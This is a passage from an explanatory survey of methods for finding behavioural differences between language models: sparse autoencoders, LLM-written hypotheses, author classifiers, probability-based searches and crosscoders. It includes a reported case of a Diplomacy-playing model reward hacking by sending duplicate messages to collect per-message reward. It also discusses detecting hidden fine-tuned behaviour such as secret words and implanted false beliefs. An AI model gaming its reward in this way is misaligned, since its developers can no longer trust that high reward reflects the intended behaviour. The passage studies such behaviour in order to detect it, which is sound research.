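For a single comparison of two models, an LLM-based method is the better starting point. It finds about as much as a sparse autoencoder, needs no special hardware and describes behavior in terms most readers understand. It is also the safer choice when the models might differ in what they leave out, such as explanations or working code, or in the overall quality of their answers.

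An SAE makes more sense for comparing one model with many others, and for a collection of responses to which new models keep being added. The efficiency argument for this is strong because it follows from how the methods work. The evidence that the SAE also finds more in such cases is weaker, since it comes from three target models, one set of prompts and a baseline that could report shared habits as distinctive. An SAE is also useful for detecting formatting, notation and damaged text, although it can miss even a fixed phrase, as it did with the "TL;DR" summaries.

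Kempf and colleagues suggest combining SAE-based detection with LLM-based summaries to capture both small details and broad behavior, but they leave this to future work. The SAE-based method already uses a language model to write its hypotheses, so a combination would have to add something more, such as letting the language model read whole response pairs in which a latent differs. A simpler option is to run both searches and give all the hypotheses to the same judge. For GPT-OSS-120B, that would have put the tables, the malformed characters and the "TL;DR" summaries on one list. A fair test would compare the pooled list with equally long lists from each method alone, since a longer list covers more responses whichever method produced it.

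## What people can do with the findings

Language models wrote most of the hypotheses discussed so far and judged nearly all of them. But people have to act on the hypotheses, and one that an LLM judge accepts may not help a developer. Someone can find a reported difference clear and still be unable to use it to tell two models apart. A difference that does help may be so obvious that anyone reading the responses would have noticed it.

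In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate hypotheses for clarity and to use them in a guessing task. The researchers compared early and late stages of one model's training instead of finished models.

### A model learning to play Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven powers fight over Europe. The players negotiate and then write their moves in secret, so they can promise an alliance and break it in the same turn. Qwen3-235B, a model from Alibaba, played France, sending messages, giving orders and keeping a diary. It was trained with reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to a higher reward more likely.

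Yan and colleagues analyzed 900 games, 36 from each of 25 successive batches. Their reader model was Google's Gemma 3 27B, with an SAE of about 262,000 latents from the Gemma Scope 2 collection. For each game, they added up each latent's activations over the text Qwen wrote. They then computed the Spearman correlation between each latent's sums and the batch number. This correlation compares rankings, so it is near 1 if later games almost always have higher sums and near −1 if they almost always have lower ones.

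A sum grows with the amount of text, unlike the binary tags described earlier. About 60% of the latents had a positive correlation, possibly because the model wrote more as training went on. For a few latents, including one for Napoleon, Yan and colleagues also counted related keywords relative to text length. These relative counts rose too, so length alone doesn't explain those trends.

Next, a language model labeled the latents and rated how interesting they were. In another request, it grouped the more interesting ones by theme, keeping rising latents separate from falling ones, and described each group with typical words and contexts. Yan and colleagues call such a group a meta-feature. The meta-feature for Napoleon combines four latents, including "empire" and "royal titles", which both rose sharply at batch 13.

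For comparison, Yan and colleagues also had a language model summarize each game, then summarize the summaries from each batch, and finally write hypotheses about how behavior changed over training.

### What changed during training

The SAE-based method mostly found habits that are visible in a short passage. In later games, the model more often spoke as an emperor, switched to languages such as French or Italian, issued ultimatums, and divided the map into "my territory" and "your domain". It also produced more garbled text. The LLM-based method found more changes in strategy, such as more attacks on Germany, more deception and fewer early defeats.

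One finding concerned reward hacking, in which a model collects reward in a way its designers did not intend. The model received 0.02 points for each message it sent during certain phases of the game, and a latent showed that it had begun sending duplicates. Yan and colleagues investigated by hand and found that the model was also writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Searches of the text confirmed both trends. The habit may have spread from the rewarded action to a similar unrewarded one, but two trends rising together in one training run don't prove it.

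In a second run, the model stopped improving. Its rewards were similar to those of the successful run until batch 9, but from batch 6 a classifier using 20 latents could distinguish games from the two runs fairly well. One latent accounted for most of the classifier's performance. It responded to correct use of the tool that ends a phase of the game, which the model had learned only in the successful run.

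This might have given the developers three batches of warning. But Yan and colleagues already knew which run had failed, and any two runs may come to differ for reasons unrelated to success. Testing the latent on new runs would show whether it predicts failure.

### Experts found most hypotheses clear

Three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing which method had produced them. Each hypothesis came with three examples. The developers answered yes or no to whether it helped them understand how behavior changed, and whether they could apply it to new examples without ambiguity:

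| Source | Hypotheses | Rated helpful | Rated clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-based method | 14 | 90% | 86% |
| Meta-features | 20 | 85% | 83% |
| Single latents | 20 | 63% | 72% |

The LLM-based method's lead over the meta-features is too small to matter. If three more of the 60 helpfulness ratings for meta-features had been positive, the two methods would have tied (author's arithmetic). The single latents did worse, but the comparison was unfair to them because Yan and colleagues had filtered the latents behind the meta-features beforehand, but drew the single latents at random from the 200 most strongly correlated with training.

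People without expert knowledge can also apply descriptions of latents. In *C$^{2}$R* (2026), a paper on reducing feature absorption, three annotators read descriptions of 30 latents and predicted which texts would activate them. Their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time, though that figure could be high partly because many texts were easy to rule out. Scores based on the annotators' predictions had a lower correlation, 0.74, with scores based on the model's.

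### Language models used the hypotheses well

Yan and colleagues tested whether the hypotheses help to tell early and late training apart. They showed three language models two excerpts of 250 tokens and asked which came from later in training, with and without a hypothesis as a hint. The hint significantly improved accuracy for 26 of 29 meta-features (90%), 9 of 20 single latents (45%) and 3 of 14 LLM-written hypotheses (21%). The meta-feature for the Napoleon persona raised accuracy by 46.8 percentage points, and the one for switching languages raised it by 34.

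The three models agreed substantially when given a hint, but hardly at all without one. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that the hypotheses carry real information. However, a hint points every model to the same behavior, so agreement would probably rise even if the hint were wrong. The models' accuracy is better evidence. When all three gave the same answer with a hint, they were right 97% of the time.

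But that accuracy depends heavily on how Yan and colleagues chose the excerpts. If a hypothesis described an increase, they took the late excerpt from passages where the latent was highly active and the early excerpt at random. Suppose a behavior appears in a share $q$ of the late excerpts and a share $p$ of the early ones. A judge who picks the excerpt with the behavior, and guesses if both or neither have it, is right with probability

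$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{q-p}{2}$$

If the behavior rises from 2% to 10% of excerpts during training, a judge who sees random excerpts will be right 54% of the time. If the late excerpts are all chosen because they contain the behavior ($q = 1$), the judge will be right 99% of the time. With the same selection, the judge would be right 95% of the time even if the behavior stayed at 10% throughout training (author's arithmetic).

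The 90% success rate therefore mainly shows that language models can recognize the described behaviors. The evidence that the behaviors became more common comes from the correlations with training. When Yan and colleagues repeated the test with both excerpts drawn at random, the average gain fell only from 8.0 to 7.0 points for SAE latents and didn't change for LLM-written hypotheses. But they don't report this check separately for meta-features, whose largest gains were several times as high.

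### People often did worse with a hint

Yan and colleagues then gave the same task to 32 volunteers, again with excerpts chosen to show the behavior. Each volunteer was to judge five pairs without a hint and the same five with one. The study covered 18 hypotheses, 12 from the SAE and 6 from the LLM-based method, with five pairs for each. These are some of the results:

| Hypothesis | Source | Accuracy with the hint | Change (points) |
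|---|---|---|---|
| Divides the map into spheres of control | SAE | 100% | +52 |
| Focuses more on attacking Germany | LLM | 89% | +41 |
| Speaks as an emperor | SAE | 83% | +35 |
| Issues ultimatums | SAE | 80% | +32 |
| Proposes formal non-aggression pacts | SAE | 33% | −15 |
| Makes fewer tool errors | SAE | 25% | −23 |
| Suffers fewer early defeats | LLM | 20% | −28 |
| Switches to foreign languages | SAE | 20% | −28 |
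| Struggles less with submitting orders | LLM | 0% | −48 |

Changes are measured against an accuracy of 48%, which is what guessing would produce. Seven of the twelve SAE-based hypotheses raised accuracy, but only one of the six LLM-written ones did. Accuracy averaged 57% with the SAE-based hypotheses and 32% with the LLM-written ones (author's arithmetic). Yan and colleagues conclude that hypotheses can be "worse than useless" to people even when they seem interesting and helpful.

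The experts had rated the LLM-written hypotheses highest, so a clear description evidently doesn't guarantee success in this task. Yan and colleagues point out that these hypotheses describe strategies, which are hard to recognize in 250 tokens. They also found that several pairs for the foreign-language hypothesis contained no foreign language. Language models had done much better with a hint about foreign languages, so a test with LLM judges can't replace a test with people.

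However, if the excerpts lacked evidence, people would probably guess and score about 50%, not 20% or 0%. The wording may explain some of the low scores. All three hypotheses that describe a decrease had an accuracy of 25% or less. To use such a hint, a volunteer has to choose the excerpt that does not show the behavior, and people in a hurry may have chosen the one that does. Wording such as "Early games contain more tool errors" might have worked better. Without these three hypotheses, the averages are 60% for the SAE and 42% for the LLM-based method (author's arithmetic).

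The samples were also very small. If each of the 32 volunteers answered five questions with a hint, there were at most 160 such answers, or about nine per hypothesis. Random guesses would get at least seven out of nine right 9% of the time, and at most two right equally often. So if all 18 hypotheses were useless, one or two would still look very good and one or two very bad (author's arithmetic). Several people also judged the same five pairs, so one misleading pair could affect several answers. The study is good evidence that hints can fail to help people, but only weak evidence about which ones.

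### Using the hypotheses as instructions

Yan and colleagues also tested whether the hypotheses could improve a model's play. They took a Qwen3 model that had not been trained on Diplomacy and added ten behaviors to its system prompt, each with three examples. Its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65, a gain of 14.2%.

The paper reports a statistically significant difference ($t=2.91$, $p=0.006$) between ten games with the added text and ten without. But the reported averages and standard deviations give this $t$ only with 20 games in each condition. With ten, $t$ would be about 2.06 and $p$ slightly above 0.05 (author's arithmetic). If the stated number of games is right, the gain is less certain than it seems.

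It is also unclear which part of the prompt helped. The added text contained 30 sample messages and diary entries, which could have taught the model to play better even if the descriptions did not help. Yan and colleagues say that all ten behaviors came from meta-features, but two of them, attacking Germany and taking calculated risks, closely match LLM-written hypotheses. Comparing the prompt with general strategic advice of the same length would show whether these particular behaviors matter.

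### Differences that affect people's preferences

A difference can identify a model without mattering to its users. *VibeCheck* tested this with Chatbot Arena votes on responses by Llama 3 70B and by GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus. Besides the classifier described earlier, which guesses the model, a second one used the same differences to predict which response the user preferred. Dunlap gives these accuracies:

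| Differences used | Which model wrote it | Which response the user preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Found in one round | 68.7% | 60.0% |
| Found in three rounds | 80.3% | 59.3% |
| Ready-made list | 72.1% | 61.1% |

The further rounds did not improve predictions of people's preferences. The abstract of *VibeCheck* reports that its method predicts preferences with 61% accuracy, but the full results give that figure for the ready-made list. Both methods did only moderately better than guessing, which would be right about half the time. People may also choose a response because it is correct, and a difference in style can't predict that.

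The style people prefer depends on the task. Responses with humor and emotional language tended to get more votes on writing prompts and fewer on technical ones, where rigorous reasoning mattered most. Across all prompts, users tended to favor humor, more formatting and fewer remarks about ethics. *VibeCheck* notes that these correlations don't show what caused the votes, since a response that seems more engaging may also be more accurate.

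*VibeCheck* reports higher accuracies in predicting preferences for mathematics (73%) and image captions (89%), but those preferences came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the figures don't measure how well the method predicts human preferences. In the mathematics test, these judges preferred GPT-4o's answer to that of Llama 3 405B 76% of the time, so always choosing GPT-4o would have been at least as accurate as the classifier.

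SAEs can also help explain people's votes. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), by Movva and colleagues, looks for latents that predict which of two responses people prefer. The latents captured 84% of the predictive signal available from dense embeddings. One latent responds to direct answers without clarifying questions. The comparison of ten models did not measure whether users like Grok-4's frequent requests for context, but applying this method to votes on its responses could show this.

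Preferences also vary between groups. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users favored jokes and informal language, while the annotators of two other datasets disliked them. Arena users tended to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic content. So a developer who learns that users prefer some habit still has to decide whether the model should have it.

### What people would notice unaided

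No published study appears to have compared people's own lists of differences between models with an SAE's findings. The comparison in *VibeCheck*, described earlier, tested only an LLM-based method. The closest SAE result is from Movva and colleagues, whose latents matched the reasons annotators had written for their preferences. But explaining a preference between two responses is a different task from searching many responses for a model's habits.

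The volunteers were 48% accurate without hints, but they saw only a few short excerpts and had little chance to learn what early and late games look like. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show that people would miss the changes in the Diplomacy model. Someone reading dozens of full games from each stage would probably notice that France had begun to speak as Napoleon.

The duplicate diary entries are better evidence than the duplicate messages that an SAE can lead experts to something new. The messages did not surprise Yan and colleagues, because the reward encouraged them, but the diary entries did. But they found the diary entries by reading the games after a latent had drawn their attention to the messages, so they might have found them without the SAE if they had read the same games for another reason.

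A fair test would give two groups of analysts the same responses and the same time, but give only one group the SAE's hypotheses. Both groups would list the differences they found, and researchers would check each one on new responses. A task from *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) could be adapted for this. Participants had 30 minutes to explore a news classifier with an SAE-based tool, and the suggested questions included whether any latents were surprising. The group without the SAE could look through individual examples and compare the two models' responses by eye, as analysts often do already, according to interviews cited in *VibeCheck*.

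## When another way of comparing models serves better

Running an SAE over responses requires only text and produces a list of behaviors that one model shows more often than another. Other methods may serve better when a developer only wants to know whether two models differ at all, or when someone has the models' weights and can look for tendencies that don't appear in the responses. These methods differ mainly in whether they require access to the text alone, the models' token probabilities, or their activations.

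### Training a classifier to name the author

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, tested how well a classifier can tell which model wrote a text. They gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 and collected 11,000 responses from each. They fine-tuned an embedding model to classify the responses, using 10,000 per model for training and the rest for testing. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU study shows large language models have distinctive styles*, the researchers themselves were right only 60% to 70% of the time when choosing between two models.

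High accuracy on new responses proves that the models write differently, since no classifier could beat guessing if they didn't. But the only output is a name. The evidence behind it lies in the weights of a neural network, where nobody can read it directly. Sun and colleagues had to alter the responses and train new classifiers to learn what kind of clue mattered:

| What the classifier received | Accuracy on the five chat models |
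|---|---|
| Original responses | 97.1% |
| Responses translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Responses paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation or formatting | 88.9% |
| Formatting marks only, with all other text replaced | 73.1% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

The models evidently differ in several ways at once, so removing one kind of clue leaves others. Word choice alone is enough to tell them apart with high accuracy, and so is the content that survives translation.

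Sun and colleagues needed other tools to identify particular habits. A logistic regression on single words and two-word phrases reached 85.5% accuracy, and its coefficients show which phrases it relied on. "Certainly", "such as" and "overall" were characteristic of GPT-4o, while "according to" and "based on" were characteristic of Claude. For differences in tone and content, they had a language model compare pairs of responses and summarize its notes, much like the LLM-based method discussed earlier.

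A classifier can combine many weak clues, so it is more sensitive than any single hypothesis. Gemini 2.5 Pro's eager openings were the largest difference in the comparison of ten models, but someone relying on them alone would distinguish its responses from the runner-up's only about 75% of the time (author's arithmetic). The classifier was at least 97% accurate on every pair of the five older models. A classifier can therefore show that an SAE's list is incomplete, if it still separates two models easily after the investigator has removed every listed habit from the text.

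Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because a better classifier might tell the models apart. Older embedding models reached only about 91% on the same five chat models. A classifier can also miss a rare but serious habit. If one model gives harmful advice in 3.4% of its responses and the other never does, that difference raises accuracy from 50% to just 51.7%. With 1,000 test responses per model, chance could easily produce a gain of that size (author's arithmetic).

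An author classifier is therefore better for detecting whether anything has changed, such as when a provider replaces a model without announcing it. It can also show which models resemble each other. When Sun and colleagues left Grok-2 out of the training data, the classifier attributed 82.8% of its responses to GPT-4o. The resemblance might come from training on GPT-4o's text, but the classifier can't establish that.

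### Comparing how well models predict existing text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and two models can assign different probabilities even when both would write the same token. Anyone can compute these probabilities for a model with public weights, but commercial services often return only a few of them, or none.

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) uses the probabilities to find kinds of text that one model predicts better than another. Instead of answering prompts, the models are run on about 80 million words from Dolma, an open collection that includes web pages, books, code and scientific papers. For each word, Tjuatja and Neubig build a vector of 770 numbers. The first 768 come from a separate model and represent the word in its context, and the last two are the probabilities that the compared models gave to the word. Two numbers among 770 would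 have little influence, so they scale up the probabilities to make up 70% of the vector's magnitude, then train an SAE with 3,000 latents on the vectors.

A latent in this SAE tends to group words that occur in similar contexts and that one model predicts better. For each latent, Tjuatja and Neubig take up to 50 of the words that activate it most. They keep the latent if the median difference in probability is above 0.1 or the median difference in log-probability is above 1, meaning one model's probability is at least 2.7 times the other's. The second rule is for rare words, whose probabilities can be close in absolute terms even when one is more than three times the other, as with 0.1% and 0.03%. A language model labels the groups, and Tjuatja and Neubig correct or discard bad labels by hand.

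Chat training made Llama 2 7B worse at predicting the collection as a whole, raising its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 9.9 to 13.9 per word. But 17 of the 26 differences the method found, including features of narrative style and certain common phrases, favored the chat version. An average over the whole collection would hide these gains.

A model that predicts a word better than another model doesn't necessarily write it more often. Tjuatja and Neubig tested this by having Llama 2 13B and OLMo 2 13B, a model from another developer, generate 500 texts each without a prompt. They chose eight strings, such as tabs and commas, from the differences they had found, and checked whether the model that predicted each string better also produced it more often. It did so to a statistically significant degree for six of the eight. This is good evidence that prediction and output are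 linked for punctuation and layout, but it is little evidence about advice or opinions, which no short string can represent.

This method works better than running an SAE over responses when the models are base models, which have had no chat training and may not answer prompts sensibly. It also suits questions about how models handle a particular kind of text, such as archaic spelling, which the larger of two models handled better in these tests. Its main drawback is that a model's predictions of existing text are only indirect evidence of how it behaves toward users. The method also needs a new SAE for every pair of models, because the SAE's input includes both models' probabilities.

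### Finding the tokens where two models disagree

The search for single tokens by Kempf and colleagues, which showed the Gemini preview choosing header symbols where the stable version chose bold text, also relies on probabilities. It scores each position $i$ of a response by

$$\text{score}^{(i)}=\frac{\text{KL}^{(i)}}{H_1^{(i)}+H_2^{(i)}}$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models' predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the entropies of the two predictions, which are high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. If one model gives a header symbol 90% and bold text 10%, and the other does the reverse, the score is 2.7. If the probabilities are 60% and 40% instead, the score drops to 0.06 (author's arithmetic).

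Kempf and colleagues used each model's 20 most likely tokens to approximate the divergence. A language model then compared the two models' continuations from the highest-scoring positions. Most of the differences were in formatting or minor wording, and the method found none of the broader changes in behavior the researchers were looking for.

The score itself probably contributes to this, because it is highest where each model is nearly certain of a different token, as often happens with formatting. If one model were more reckless, that could show up in dozens of ways, so no single token would stand out. Similarly, Pope and colleagues point out that methods that compare only the first token of an answer can miss differences, since two models can agree on that token and still differ in how they hedge or justify what follows.

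*Diff Mining* (2026) reports a more favorable result for token predictions. It compares logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities, and finds that small shifts in them, even on unrelated text, can reveal what a model was fine-tuned for. The two results are compatible, because fine-tuning for one purpose may push many predictions in the same direction, while a general update to a commercial model need not.

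For now, the divergence search is most useful for finding exactly where in a response two models begin to differ, for instance to confirm a suspected change in formatting.

### Learning one set of latents for two models

A crosscoder compares the activations of two models directly. It resembles an SAE, but it has an encoder and a decoder for each model and a single set of latents between them. Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder computes

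$$\mathbf{z}=\text{TopK}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathbf{W}^A\mathbf{x}^A+\mathbf{W}^B\mathbf{x}^B\right)\right),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^A=\mathbf{D}^A\mathbf{z},\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^B=\mathbf{D}^B\mathbf{z}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}^A$ and $\mathbf{x}^B$ are the two models' activations, and TopK sets all but the largest entries to zero. Each latent $i$ has one pattern for rebuilding model A's activations, $\mathbf{d}_i^A$, and another for model B's, $\mathbf{d}_i^B$. The relative size of the two patterns shows which model the latent belongs to:

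$$R_i^A=\frac{\lVert\mathbf{d}_i^A\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{d}_i^A\rVert+\lVert\mathbf{d}_i^B\rVert}$$

A value near 1 means that the latent matters only for model A, and a value near 0.5 means that both models share it.

Training favors shared latents, because a latent that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the error twice. This can hide differences between the models. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) suggests that the usual training objective overestimates how much two models share when their activations are very different.

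*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, by Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken, addresses this by reserving some latents for each model in advance. A latent reserved for model A cannot help rebuild model B's activations, so training does not push it to become shared. Earlier crosscoder studies of language models had compared a model with its own fine-tuned version, but Jiralerspong and Bricken compared models with different architectures. These models split text differently, so they also had to match up the tokens.

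### Differences in values, tested by intervention

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B and found a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party among those reserved for Qwen, and one for American exceptionalism among those reserved for Llama. They also found narrower Qwen latents for official Chinese positions on subjects such as Taiwan and Hong Kong. They then compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, and found a latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted material in GPT-OSS-20B and another for alignment with the party in the DeepSeek model. DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B, however, so the second party-alignment latent isn't an independent replication of the first.

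Jiralerspong and Bricken steered the models to test whether the latents affect behavior. They added a latent's pattern to the activations, or subtracted it, while the model was writing. Qwen normally refused to answer when asked about Tiananmen Square. Adding the party latent produced propaganda, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. Claude Opus 4.1 rated responses to 30 prompts on how closely they followed the party's narratives and whether they were still coherent. Steering had a strong effect in Qwen and almost none in Llama.

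The evidence about American exceptionalism is weaker. Llama's normal response was balanced. Adding the latent made it assert American superiority, but subtracting the latent had no interpretable effect. Llama can be pushed toward such claims along this direction more easily than Qwen can, but the test doesn't show that Llama makes them in ordinary use.

Adding the copyright latent made GPT-OSS-20B refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright concerns. Subtracting it stopped the model from refusing requests for protected texts, but the model mostly made up the text instead of reciting it. This latent is also the study's best example of open-ended discovery, because earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect the ideological latents but not this one.

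They picked these examples from a much longer list and acknowledge that most latents reserved for one model don't correspond to a meaningful difference in behavior. The results also varied across the five crosscoders they trained with different settings or random starting points. The broad party latent appeared in all five, the one for American exceptionalism in four, and the narrower Chinese ones in two or three. A latent's absence from one run is therefore weak evidence that the models agree.

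### Small changes from narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a model's activations only slightly, so an ordinary crosscoder tends to spend its latents on everything that stayed the same. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the training objective that rewards the crosscoder for predicting the change itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta=\left\lVert(\mathbf{x}^{\text{ft}}-\mathbf{x}^{\text{base}})-(\mathbf{D}^{\text{ft}}-\mathbf{D}^{\text{base}})\,\mathbf{z}_\Delta\right\rVert^2$$

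The first bracket is the difference between the fine-tuned and the original model's activations, and $\mathbf{z}_\Delta$ contains only the latents not designated as shared. Some of the training text comes from the two models' responses, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more prominent.

Kassem and colleagues tested this on ten model organisms. One was a Llama model they had trained to treat false statements about baking as true. The original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it endorsed the claim when they added the latent their method had found. By their count, the method found a latent with a confirmed effect in all ten organisms, while the best earlier crosscoder did so in six.

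Kassem and colleagues knew what each model had learned, which made the right latent easier to recognize. They also included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training by default, but report that leaving it out didn't change the results qualitatively. A control experiment gives more confidence that the method doesn't find differences where none exist. For two identical copies of a model, the relative sizes $R_i$ all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so no latent appeared to belong to just one copy.

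### When access to the weights is worth using

Internal methods may reveal a disposition that the collected text doesn't show. The strongest example comes from model organisms trained to keep a word secret. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a natural language autoencoder to put into words the difference between each organism's activations and the original model's. The method identified the secret word for most of the organisms, often without the fine-tuned model writing anything.

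A simpler method, the Activation Difference Lens, relies on the same kind of signal. It averages the difference between the two models' activations over the first few tokens of many unrelated texts, then translates the result into likely words (*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, 2026). In the comparison by Kassem and colleagues, it identified the purpose of fine-tuning about as well as their crosscoder in three of four kinds of model organism and better in the fourth. The two methods were tested differently, so the ranking is tentative. An investigator with access to the weights could still reasonably try the lens first, since it requires no crosscoder.

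These successes don't prove that a crosscoder would have found the gender assumption that both text methods missed in the fine-tuned Gemma model. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it, but Kassem and colleagues did not include that model among the ten they tested.

An internal difference also needs more interpretation than a difference in text. Users will notice if one model offers further help twice as often as another, but a latent found in only one model may have no visible effect. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a concept, so a familiar concept may look new. They advise treating it as a hypothesis whenever a latent appears to be exclusive to one model.

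Crosscoders require the models' weights, which are unavailable for most commercial models, so the only practical way to choose between two commercial chatbots is to compare their responses. Even with the weights, an investigator normally has to train a new crosscoder for each pair of models. But a developer checking a fine-tuned model for hidden behavior already has the weights and should use them, because a model with hidden behavior may give ordinary responses to ordinary prompts.

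The two approaches can also support each other. The latent for party alignment gives an investigator reason to ask any model, open or closed, about Tiananmen Square and Taiwan. Comparing the answers would show whether this alignment affects what users read.

| Method | Access needed | Kind of difference found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE run over responses | Text | Habits that recur in responses | Misses what the prompts don't bring out |
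| Author classifier | Text, preferably thousands of responses per model | Whether the models differ, and how strongly | Doesn't name the difference |
| BehaviorBox | Probabilities for existing text | Words and contexts that one model predicts better | Indirect evidence about behavior |
| Divergence between predictions | Probabilities for the likeliest tokens | Exact points of disagreement | Finds mostly formatting |
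| Crosscoder with reserved latents | Weights of both models | Concepts represented in only one model | Many false leads, and results vary between runs |
| Delta-Crosscoder | Weights of the original and fine-tuned models | Small changes from narrow fine-tuning | Tested mainly on known, deliberately trained behaviors |
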